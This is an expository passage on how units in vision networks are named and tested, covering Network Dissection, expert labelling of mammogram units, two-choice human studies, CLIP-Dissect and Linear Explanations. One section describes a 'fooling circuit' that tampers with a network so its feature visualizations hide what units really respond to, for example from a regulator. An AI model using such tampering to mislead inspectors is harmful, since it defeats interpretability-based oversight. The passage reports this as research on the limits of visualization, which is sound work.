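Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) offer a partial defence of object detectors in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, though they don't discuss the study by Gale and colleagues. They examined a VGG-16 trained on Places365, which has scene categories such as "hangar" and "runway" but none for airplanes. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer nevertheless responded to airplanes. They tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on, by counting an image as an airplane whenever the unit's highest activation exceeded a fixed cut-off. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of airplane images detected and the share of other images correctly rejected, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

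This is far better than chance, but it doesn't rule out the problem Gale and colleagues describe. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are airplanes, so 50,000 images spread evenly across the categories would include 100 airplanes. If the unit makes errors equally often on both kinds of image, with a hit rate of 85.6% and a false-alarm rate of 14.4%, it would find about 86 of those airplanes and raise about 7,200 false alarms on the other 49,900 images. Whether the unit deserves the name "airplane detector" depends on whether it has to separate airplanes from an equal number of other images or pick them out of a large collection. Unit 150 is also a single, well-chosen example.

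The same researchers also switched units off by setting their output to zero. For each scene category, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy on that category. The four most important units for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered the balanced accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 categories hardly changed (53.3% before, 52.6% after). When they removed the other 492 units instead, the balanced accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%. Other categories behaved similarly. Removing a category's top 20 units lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average.

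Bau and colleagues conclude that object detection by these units is not spurious. Their experiment of removing units shows that the network relies on them, and that the units important to many categories tend to match a nameable concept more closely. But it doesn't test whether the units' names are correct. If the "snow" unit actually responded to any large white area, removing it would harm the recognition of ski resorts just as much.

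### When crowd workers lack the vocabulary

To name a unit, a rater must also know the right word. Most people can name a lamp, but a crowd worker looking at a patch of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) would probably see only grey and white smudges.

In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) therefore relied on two breast-imaging radiologists and a medical physicist. All three were co-authors, so they knew the purpose of the study, unlike the 2014 crowd workers. The researchers had adapted AlexNet, VGG-16, Inception-v3 (a successor to GoogLeNet) and ResNet-152 to detect cancer in mammograms. The training patches were labeled only as positive or negative for cancer.

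The experts reviewed lists of 40 to 50 units from a network's final layer, since the networks had too many units to examine them all. Each list combined units whose top patches mostly contained cancer with units selected at random. For each unit, the experts said whether the patches showed a recognizable phenomenon and, if so, described it and how it related to breast cancer. They could also open the whole mammogram, which gave them context that crowd workers lacked when they saw only cropped images.

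The researchers compared the descriptions of 134 units with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting mammograms. Many matched, and the experts identified units for calcified vessels, masses with spiculated (spiky) edges and distortions in tissue structure. One VGG-16 unit responded to the pectoral muscle, which has no BI-RADS category. Some other units had no clear connection with cancer, and others mixed masses with calcifications (calcium deposits). The comparison is qualitative, and we can't use it to estimate what share of all units would match because the researchers chose some units for their cancerous patches.

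Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMiner*, chose units more systematically. They considered it infeasible to annotate all 2,048 units in the last layer of a ResNet-152, so they ranked them by influence. They defined influence as a unit's highest activation on an image multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. For each of three classes (normal, benign and malignant), they kept the 20 units that were most often influential. These 60 units were only 3% of the layer, but they filled 59% to 76% of the places among the eight most influential units per image, depending on the class.

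A radiologist and a medical physicist examined the 60 units, and at least one of them named a medical phenomenon for 45 (75%). This is close to the share of interpretable units in AlexNet's last layer, but the test was weaker because a name from one expert was enough and nobody else voted on it. Neither mammogram study reports how often the experts gave the same answer.

The names were useful for examining mistakes. In one case the network classified a benign mass as malignant, although the experts had labelled its most influential unit as detecting calcified vessels, a benign finding. A doctor who saw that label would have had a reason to doubt the result.

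More recent studies with medical experts provide some of the missing checks. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), four pathologists independently assigned synthetic tissue images to one of eight cancer types or marked them as uncertain. Each image represented a group of similar activations rather than a single unit. With a fixed list of answers, individual experts can be compared, but they can't name anything unexpected.

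In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features from a network that processes medical text. They used a four-point scale to predict whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages, and all three errors were misses. The researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is only weak evidence about typical features.

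## How can understanding of a unit be tested without asking for a name?

A person who cannot describe a unit's theme may still be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. The two-choice test measures that ability. The person sees example images for a unit and then picks which of two new images activates it more. The network's activations determine the right answer, so nobody has to judge a written description. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The share of correct answers for a unit is its human interpretability score.

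Borowski and colleagues introduced the test in 2020. They adapted it from forward simulation, a task in which people receive an input and an explanation and guess what a program will compute. Earlier studies of this kind had asked about a network's final decision, but Borowski and colleagues asked about units in its middle layers.

### One trial, step by step

Suppose a unit responds to stripes. A trial for it could run like this:

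1. The right side of the screen shows nine images that activate the unit strongly, among them a zebra and a deckchair.
2. The left side shows nine images that activate it weakly, such as fog or a plain wall. Researchers call all 18 images the references.
3. Two new photographs, the queries, appear in the centre. One is a crosswalk, from the top of the unit's ranking, and the other is a bowl of soup, from the bottom.
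4. The participant decides which query belongs with the images on the right and clicks a number beside it, from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident).
5. The program marks the correct query, so participants can learn from their mistakes.

The participant can choose the crosswalk without thinking of the word "stripes". A vague idea, which could raise a unit's precision in the labelling task, helps here only if it distinguishes the two queries. But a correct answer doesn't show why the participant chose it, since someone who believes the unit responds to black-and-white contrast would also choose the crosswalk.

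Borowski and colleagues made the test easy because they wanted to know how well people could do at best. They ranked ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by activation, then took the strong query from ranks 91 to 110 and the weak one from the bottom 20. The scores are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a measure of how well people predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs.

### Photographs compared with synthetic images

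In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks completed laboratory trials on 45 units from GoogLeNet. They saw photographs as references in some trials, synthetic images made with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert in others, and no references in the rest. The queries were always photographs.

With no references, participants scored close to 50%. Synthetic images raised their accuracy to 82%, so these images do carry information about the unit. Photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, raised it to 92%. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

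A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of references and left out the weakly activating ones in some trials. In 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison online with crowd workers, using some of the units from the first experiment.

| Experiment | Strong references | Weak references | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
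| First laboratory experiment | 9 | 9 | 92% | 82% |
| Second laboratory experiment | 9 | 9 | 91% | 72% |
| Second laboratory experiment | 1 | 0 | 73% | 65% |
| Online replication | 9 | 9 | 84% | 65% |

Scores were higher for photographs than for synthetic images in every comparison. With nine references on each side, scores also varied more across experiments for synthetic images (65% to 82%) than for photographs (84% to 92%).

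Borowski and colleagues argue that the test should use natural images as queries because people want explanations of how a network handles such images, though this might give photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images as explanations. Synthetic images also activate a unit about ten times as strongly as the best photographs. The researchers tried stopping the optimization once the activation matched that of a photograph, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything.

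Thirteen of the participants in the second experiment were laypeople, and they did about as well as the experts. This result made crowd workers a reasonable choice for later studies. Participants did only slightly better on units that the researchers had picked because they looked easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones.

Individual units differed much more. The easy ones tended to respond to a clear object part or shape. For one of the hardest units, only four of ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images, but nine did with photographs. For another it was the other way round. Ten answers per unit is a small sample, but these cases suggest that a low score can come from the choice of reference images as well as from the unit. The researchers said they were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

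### Predicting what happens when part of an image is covered

Synthetic images are supposed to isolate what drives a unit, for example the feathers without the rest of the bird. The two-choice test doesn't check this directly, since a participant who looks for birds will usually find the feathers too. So in 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict how changing an image would affect the unit.

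In one experiment, participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and chose the copy that activated the unit more. Each copy had a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered by a patch in the average colour of the pixels underneath. The patch was first tried at positions across the photograph, then placed where the activation fell furthest in one copy and where it stayed highest in the other. If the unit responds to a dog's head, the right choice is the copy in which the head is still visible.

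Each crowd worker saw only one kind of reference. There were nine strongly activating references per trial, and no weakly activating ones.

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66–67% |

All four kinds of reference helped by 6 or 7 percentage points, and synthetic images helped no more than the others. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so careless answers cannot explain the low scores.

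Participants without references scored above 50% because the photograph contains clues. A unit often responds to the main object, so a person can choose the copy in which that object is less covered. Three of the researchers applied this rule and averaged 63%. Choosing the copy whose patch hides the more uniform area, such as blue sky, also gave 63%. References therefore added about four points over either rule. The three researchers' majority vote on the main object was right 70% of the time, although a vote of three people is not quite comparable with the average of single participants.

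Accuracy was higher when the two copies differed more in activation. Participants did well on one unit that apparently responded to yellow and black together, but on most units they were close to chance or only a little above it.

The patch covers 40% of the image's width and height, so it can hide a dog's eye and most of its face at once. A participant who had learned from synthetic images that a unit responds to the eye alone would often be unable to use that knowledge. The experiment rules out a large general advantage for synthetic images of this kind, but a finer intervention might still reveal a small one.

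### Less extreme queries

Queries from the very top and bottom of a ranking test only a small part of a unit's behaviour. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues made the two-choice test harder by choosing queries closer to the middle while keeping the references at the extremes. They used ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50, a version trained on captioned images.

The strong queries came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Even at the 99th percentile, thousands of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images activate the unit more strongly.

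| Version of the test | Position of the strong query | Approximate number of images with higher activation |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | just below the references | 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | 12,000 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | 60,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | 180,000 |

With photographs as references, accuracy already fell sharply at the 99th percentile, and it fell further in the harder versions. With synthetic images, it fell close to chance at the 99th percentile, and the researchers did not test them further. Almost every unit became harder to predict. A high score in the easy version did not reliably predict how much a unit's score would drop, so the easy test cannot identify the units that people understand over a wider range.

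Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the harder test was fair. Suppose a unit's activations formed two peaks, a small one at high activations for cats and a larger one at lower activations for cars. The references would then all show cats and the strong query would show a car, so even a perfect understanding of the references would not help. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 random GoogLeNet units and found that each had a single peak with a smooth tail. They concluded that the harder queries belong to the same range of behaviour as the easy ones.

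This supports their case but isn't conclusive, partly because the 15 units came from GoogLeNet, while the harder test used two other networks. A polysemantic unit can also produce a plot with only one peak. If its activations for cats and for cars each tail off gradually and overlap, their sum also tails off gradually.

The drop in accuracy also fits the false alarms that Gale and colleagues found. If a supposed lamp detector also responds at the 99th percentile to many other things, a participant who looks for a lamp in the queries will often fail, mainly because the label is inaccurate.

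### Synthetic images that show something unrelated

If people learn so little from synthetic images about slightly weaker activations, the images may represent a unit's normal behaviour poorly. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a unit's synthetic image can even be completely unrelated to its normal behaviour. They altered GoogLeNet so that a unit responded to one thing in photographs while its synthetic image showed another.

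Their "fooling circuit" uses the fact that a program can easily tell a photograph from an image that began as random noise. Take a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to donuts. A small added classifier *E* outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a very large constant *k*, the circuit computes

*B* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*)

*C* = ReLU(*F* − *k*(1 − *E*))

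*A* = *B* + *C*

Suppose *D* is 2, *F* is 7 and *k* is 1,000. For a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is 0, *C* is 7 and the new unit *A* copies the feather unit. For a synthetic image, *E* is 0, so *B* is 2, *C* is 0 and *A* copies the donut unit. Gradient ascent starts from noise, where only the donut half of the circuit is active, so it produces a donut even though *A* does not respond to donuts in photographs.

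Geirhos and colleagues built such a circuit for every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer and shuffled all the synthetic images. They could also make the units show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because of the classifier's occasional mistakes.

A second method, which needs no classifier, adds to each unit an extra term with a threshold so high that no photograph reaches it. Synthetic images activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so they pass the threshold, and the extra term then determines what they look like. In one ResNet-50 layer, this gave all 512 units nearly the same synthetic image, with no change in accuracy.

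Somebody has to tamper with a network to produce these effects. Geirhos and colleagues mention a company that wants to hide something from a regulator, but they mainly treat this as proof that synthetic images may not reflect normal behaviour. The more practical question is whether something similar happens in ordinary networks.

One test compared how an unaltered GoogLeNet processes photographs and synthetic images of the same category. If a synthetic image of a cat shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat. The test scored the similarity of activations in each layer, with 1 set to the similarity of two photographs from the same category and 0 to that of two photographs from different categories. Synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In the middle of the network,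 a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, because a synthetic image can have unusual colours or textures and still show the right object. The difference in the layers that respond to object parts is harder to dismiss. However, the check covers only last-layer units, whose categories researchers know in advance, so it gives only indirect evidence about units in the middle of a network.

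### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what synthetic images can reveal. Even if optimization finds the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, these two images and their activations are generally not enough to predict the unit's response to any other image.

For example, suppose two units each take a single input, the brightness *x* of a pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One computes *x*¹⁰ and the other computes *x*⁰·¹. Both output their minimum of 0 for black and their maximum of 1 for white, so their synthetic images are identical. For a medium grey of 0.5, the first unit outputs 0.001 and the second 0.93. Even someone who knows that the activation always rises with brightness cannot tell from the synthetic images whether grey activates the unit strongly or weakly.

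For someone who knows only the unit's lowest and highest activations, the safest prediction is the midpoint, which can be wrong by up to half of the unit's range. The proof shows that no way of reading the images guarantees a smaller error, whether the function is a neural network or one that only increases. Exact prediction is possible for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

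The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. People who saw synthetic images in the two-choice test scored between 65% and 82%, so real units are evidently more regular than the worst case. The argument also applies to some extent to photographs, because top-activating images show only the upper end of a unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to form ideas about a unit but not to confirm them, and always combining them with other methods such as photographs. They add that photographs are not immune to manipulation either.

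The results so far concern the 2017 recipe. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the real image patches that activate the unit most, instead of maximizing the unit's activation. It also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that grass behind a bird does not end up in the image for a beak detector. In the paper's tests, which included a user study, the images were easier to understand than those from earlier methods.

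*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares three newer methods on 100 sparse-autoencoder features. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of four synthetic images conveyed a shared concept, without knowing which method produced it. The paper's own method, EnergyDPS, received the highest ratings. But a clear image can still give a false impression of a unit, and the raters did not have to predict activations.

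### Right answers by elimination

Photographs pose their own problem in the two-choice test because participants can answer without knowing what the unit responds to. In interviews, some of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they worked by exclusion. If one query obviously resembled the weakly activating references, they chose the other.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common, but the weakly activating references make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector. One of the two queries shows corn, so the other must be right.

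To measure how much this shortcut helps, Colin and colleagues ran a control experiment with units from the 2023 study. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, around rank 25,000 of 50,000, which carry little or no information about what activates the unit. If the test measured only understanding of the unit, participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (51.3% to 55.9%).

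Knowing what a unit does not respond to is arguably also a kind of understanding, though the network itself may make little use of that information. Borowski and colleagues, for example, recorded activations before the ReLU. If corn gives a strongly negative activation and a plain wall a slightly negative one, later layers receive zero for both.

The size of the shortcut differs between the two networks, which complicates any comparison of their scores. In the 2023 comparison of nine networks, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines from these scores and find that ViT-B/32 then ranks above ResNet-50.

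Subtracting the baseline is one possible correction, but it puts the network with the higher baseline at a disadvantage. ResNet-50 starts at 60%, so it can gain at most 40 points, while ViT-B/32 can gain up to 46.4. The last row of the table divides each network's gain by the largest gain possible, a calculation that is not in the paper by Colin and colleagues.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
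| Score in the two-choice test | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain over the baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Gain divided by the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

By this measure the two networks are practically equal, at about 57%, and the reversal disappears.

The division follows from a simple model of what participants do. Suppose that they understand the unit in a share *g* of the trials and always answer those correctly. In the other trials they fall back on elimination and are right at the baseline rate *b*. Their total score *s* is then

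*s* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*b*

which gives

*g* = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Subtraction gives *s* − *b*, which equals *g*(1 − *b*). If this model is right, subtraction underestimates understanding, and does so more for the network with the higher baseline. The model may be wrong, since people probably combine partial understanding with elimination in the same trial, but the data don't support subtraction either.

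The baselines are also uncertain by about two points in each direction. Across their confidence intervals, subtracting the baseline from the original score leaves a gain of 21.0 to 24.9 points for ResNet-50 and 24.1 to 28.7 for ViT-B/32, so the ranges overlap slightly even without counting uncertainty in the original scores. The control experiment establishes that elimination inflates scores by different amounts in different networks, but not which of these two networks has the clearer units.

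Colin and colleagues dropped the two-choice test for their main study. In one of the replacement tasks, participants see a single new image and click where they expect the feature to be, so they can't answer by ruling out a wrong image.

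## How does software name units?

A person has to spend time on every unit to name it and predict its responses, and ResNet-152 has 55 times as many units as AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues argued that human evaluation does not scale to networks as large as ResNet, which was their motive for Network Dissection (2017), a program that names units automatically. Later programs have replaced almost every part of Network Dissection, but most still record what activates a unit and then search for words that fit.

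### Network Dissection step by step

Network Dissection still needs people to label a set of photographs, but they do this only once, and the program can reuse the labels for any number of units. The set, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), merges five existing collections and covers 1,197 concepts: 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. These figures add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words count in two categories. Most labels apply to individual pixels, though scene and texture labels cover a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

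For each unit, the program does the following:

1. It runs all of Broden's images through the network and records the unit's activation maps.
2. It enlarges the maps and highlights the pixels above the unit's 0.5% threshold, as described earlier.
3. For every concept, it compares the highlighted pixels with the labelled ones and calculates the intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
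4. It picks the concept with the highest IoU. If the IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

With *M* for the highlighted pixels and *L* for the pixels labelled with the concept, the third step computes

IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

The program adds up the intersection and union areas over all images before it divides, so each unit gets a single IoU per concept. It skips images that have no label in the concept's category. An image without any texture labels, for example, doesn't lower a unit's IoU for a texture.

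### What does a cut-off of 0.04 imply?

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images of 100,000 pixels, or 100 million pixels in total. The threshold highlights 0.5% of them, which is 500,000. Lamps cover 300,000 pixels, and 100,000 of those are highlighted:

| | Lamp | Not lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Not highlighted | 200,000 | 99,300,000 |

The IoU is 100,000 / (100,000 + 400,000 + 200,000) = 0.14. The unit easily passes as a lamp detector, although four fifths of the area it highlights is not lamp. An overlap of about 31,000 pixels would be enough to reach the threshold of 0.04, and then 94% of the highlighted area would be something else. That overlap is still about 20 times the 1,500 pixels expected by chance. A unit that barely passes therefore has a real association with lamps, but "lamp" may be a poor description of most of what activates it.

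The cut-off is so low partly because the highlighted area is always 0.5% of the total, whatever the size of the concept. If grass covered 13 million of the 100 million pixels, a unit that highlighted nothing but grass would have an IoU of only 500,000 / 13,000,000 = 0.038 and would fail. A concept that covers 15,000 pixels would fail too, even if the unit highlighted all of them. The maps are also coarse. One cell of the 13 × 13 map in AlexNet's last convolutional layer covers about 17 × 17 pixels of a photograph, so its highlighted regions can't follow an object's outline closely.

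Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change how many units count as detectors but not which networks have more of them. The number of detectors in a single network is therefore fairly arbitrary. Some units score well above the 0.04 cut-off. ResNet and DenseNet, for example, have bus and airplane detectors with an IoU above 0.25. Two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.25 share 40% of their area.

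### How often do people accept the labels?

The table gives the share of yes votes that the program's labels received in the rating experiment on AlexNet described earlier.

| Convolutional layer | All labels | Colour units | Texture units | Object units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 44% | 26% | 0% (2 units) |
| 2 | 56% | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| 3 | 54% | 55% | 42% | 57% |
| 4 | 59% | 42% | 54% | 65% |
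| 5 | 71% | 67% | 39% | 75% |

The program did worst in the first layer because, according to Bau and colleagues, Broden's colours and textures match a good description for only a minority of the units there. It did best on objects in the last layer. On that layer's 23 texture units, the program scored 39%, compared with 96% for human phrases, so people could name the textures but the program often gave the wrong names.

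These percentages cover only the 882 units that people had already found interpretable. Their average, weighted by the number of units in each layer, is about 58%. If the labels of the other 494 units all count as failures, the figure for the whole network drops to about 37%.

The program can't find a concept that is missing from Broden. A unit that responds to splashes of water, for instance, can at best get the label "water". Adding a concept means outlining it by hand in many images. In their 2020 study of the airplane unit, Bau, Zhu and colleagues replaced the hand-made outlines with outlines from a segmentation program, but that program can also label only the concepts in its training data.

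### MILAN: learning from human descriptions

One way to escape a fixed dictionary is to generate the description word by word. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, which introduced the MILANNOTATIONS collection, used its 60,000 descriptions of 20,000 units to train a captioning program called MILAN. The program sees the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the active regions marked, and looks for a description *d* that maximizes

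log *p*(*d* | images) − 0.2 · log *p*(*d*)

The first term is high if a person would be likely to write *d* for these images. The second lowers the score of phrases that people write for many different units. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 10% for these images and 5% in general, while "grass near animals" has 8% and 0.01%. "Animals" scores −1.7 and "grass near animals" scores −0.7, so the more specific phrase ranks higher.

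On a ResNet-152 that was left out of the training data, MILAN's descriptions had a similarity of 0.35 to the human ones, compared with 0.25 for Network Dissection's labels. This is weak evidence of quality, because the label "depictions" scored higher than every program on this kind of comparison. MILAN wrongly described brass instruments as noodle dishes and gave other units vague descriptions such as "similar color patterns".

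### CLIP-Dissect: matching activations to words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids collecting labels by using CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One network converts an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the other does the same for a text. Training makes the two embeddings similar if the text describes the image. CLIP can therefore estimate how well any word fits any image, so a researcher can add a concept by typing it into a list.

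CLIP-Dissect first scores every probing image against every word in a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words. It then records the unit's mean activation on each image and selects the word whose scores best match those activations.

The last step is harder than it sounds. The obvious choice, the cosine similarity between the two columns of numbers, works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the unit. The measure that worked best uses only the top 100 images. For a word *t*, it computes

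score(*t*) = Σₓ log(1 − *w*ₓ + *w*ₓ · *p*(*t* | *x*)) − log *p*(*t*)

Here *p*(*t* | *x*) is the probability CLIP gives to the word for image *x*. The weight *w*ₓ is the assumed probability that the image really belongs to the unit's concept, and it falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth. A word that doesn't fit the top image at all loses 6.2 points (the logarithm of 0.002), while one that doesn't fit the hundredth loses 3.5. One odd image therefore lowers a word's score without ruling the word out. The last term estimates how well the word fits the top images of the layer's units in general, so words that suit every unit lose points.

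Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the final layer of ResNet-50, where training gives each unit a known category. With the 1,000 category names as the word list, CLIP-Dissect named 95% of the units correctly, compared with only 16% using cosine similarity. They also compared it with Network Dissection on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using the same images and concepts. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the final units correctly and Network Dissection 44%, even though only Network Dissection used the pixel labels.

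The final layer is an easy case because every unit there has one correct name and the list contains it. Hidden units have no correct names to check against. One indirect test was to predict an image's category using only the label of the hidden unit that contributed most to its classification. CLIP-Dissect's labels gave the right category for 10.3% of images, compared with 3.4% for Network Dissection's and 2.3% for MILAN's. A high score isn't possible on this test because the most influential unit often detects something other than the category.

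Oikarinen and Weng also asked crowd workers whether the labels of random hidden units matched each unit's ten top images. On a scale from 1 to 5, the labels averaged 3.57 across two ResNets. Randomly chosen words averaged 2.61, so part of the labels' score comes from generous or careless raters.

The program labelled five layers of ResNet-50, 3,904 units in all, in under four minutes. On the same hardware, MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than four hours.

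It can find concepts that the probing images don't contain. With CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of birds, it identified the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. The dataset's images of dolphins and dinosaurs were enough to identify a unit for the little blue heron, because CLIP and the unit ranked them similarly.

CLIP-Dissect's typical mistakes come from using one number per image and ignoring where in the image the unit is active. In the first layer of ResNet-152, it gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. It also missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds.

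### Linear Explanations: describing the whole range

All the programs so far describe a unit's highest activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's total effect on the network comes from the images that activate it most. They set the units of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, the error measure used in training, on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

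| Images included | Average share of a unit's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (as in MILAN) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (as in CLIP-Dissect) | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 10% |
| Top 5,000 | 31% |
| Top 25,000 | 77% |

Removing a unit affects a top-100 image about eight times as much as an average one, but these images are so few that they account for very little of the total effect. Some of the rest may be small, unspecific changes, since removing a unit alters the output for any image on which it was active. Even so, a label based on 15 images leaves out most of what a unit does.

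A Linear Explanation is a weighted sum of concepts that predicts the activation for any image:

predicted activation = *w*₁ · *p*(concept 1) + *w*₂ · *p*(concept 2) + …

The probabilities come either from the dataset's category labels or from SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP. The program fits the weights on 70% of the images in two stages. First, a regression that penalizes the number and size of the weights narrows thousands of concepts to the promising ones. A search then adds concepts one by one, each time trying the ten remaining candidates with the largest weights. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if adding another would hardly improve the prediction.

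For example, the explanation of unit 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If a photograph certainly shows a snowmobile and has a 50% chance of showing a sled, these terms predict an activation of 2.78 + 0.99, or about 3.8. The unit also responds to dogs and similar animals at lower activations, but the earlier programs described only the snow, which dominates the images that activate it most.

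To compare methods, Oikarinen and Weng used a different SigLIP model to predict activations from each explanation on 10,000 images not used in the fitting. They first scored the correlation between predicted and real activations. They then replaced the network's real activations with the predicted ones and scored how well its outputs were preserved. On this second score, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the unit's average activation. The table gives the results for the last stage of ResNet-50.

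| Method | Correlation | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Linear Explanations (category labels) | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.38 | 0.073 |

MILAN comes last here, although it beat Network Dissection on similarity to human descriptions. Linear Explanations do best, but with a correlation of 0.38 they account for only about 14% of the variation in activation (0.38² ≈ 0.14). The replacement scores are low for every method.

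The comparison also favours Linear Explanations to some extent. They can use up to ten concepts, with weights fitted to the full range of activations, whereas the other methods produce one phrase meant to describe the top images. Using SigLIP both to write and to test explanations could also favour them, but their lead remained when Oikarinen and Weng switched to a simulator from another model family. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used crowd workers instead of SigLIP to judge explanations, and also ranked Linear Explanations best overall.

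### Language models as investigators

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* introduces Describe-and-Dissect, a method that combines several existing models and needs no training. A captioning model describes crops from the images that most strongly activate a unit, a language model condenses the captions into candidate labels, and an image generator makes pictures of the candidates.

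The crops may be a weakness. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, found that the method often produced very broad labels, such as "various perched creatures", and they blame crops that are hard to recognize out of context. In their tests on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the method did slightly worse than CLIP-Dissect on generated images, but on real images its labels had twice the correlation with the unit's activations.

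MAIA (2024), the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, lets a language model run its own experiments. The version in *AnyBottle* (2026) can look up a unit's top images, generate new images from text, edit existing ones and measure how strongly the unit responds to each. The model writes short programs that use these tools, revises its hypothesis after each result and must conclude after 25 rounds. For example, if a unit's top images all show dogs in snow, the agent can edit out the snow and see whether the activation drops. A search through existing photographs might never find two images that match so closely apart from the snow.

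The original MAIA used GPT-4 with vision. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) extends MAIA's tools and works with later models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zaigrajew and colleagues object that these agents are large, complex and themselves hard to interpret.

### Contrastive Semantic Projection: what the top images don't share with others

Some objects often appear together in photographs, which misleads software as well as people. Software may label a unit "cat" when it responds to cartons, because cats like to sit in them. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using both the images that activate a unit most strongly and similar images that activate it only weakly.

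The program takes the 30 top images for a unit. For each one it finds the most similar image, as measured by CLIP, among those that activate the unit less than average. For a cat in a carton, this might be a cat on a sofa. It then removes from the first image's embedding *u* the part that points in the direction of the second image's embedding *v*:

*u*_new = *u* − γ(*u* · *v*)*v*

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two, the first for "carton" and the second for "cat". If *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *v* = (0, 1), "cat" is the better label before the removal. With γ = 1, *u*_new is (0.6, 0), and with γ = 0.5 it is (0.6, 0.4), so "carton" is the better label in both cases. The program averages the corrected embeddings, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the label closest to the average.

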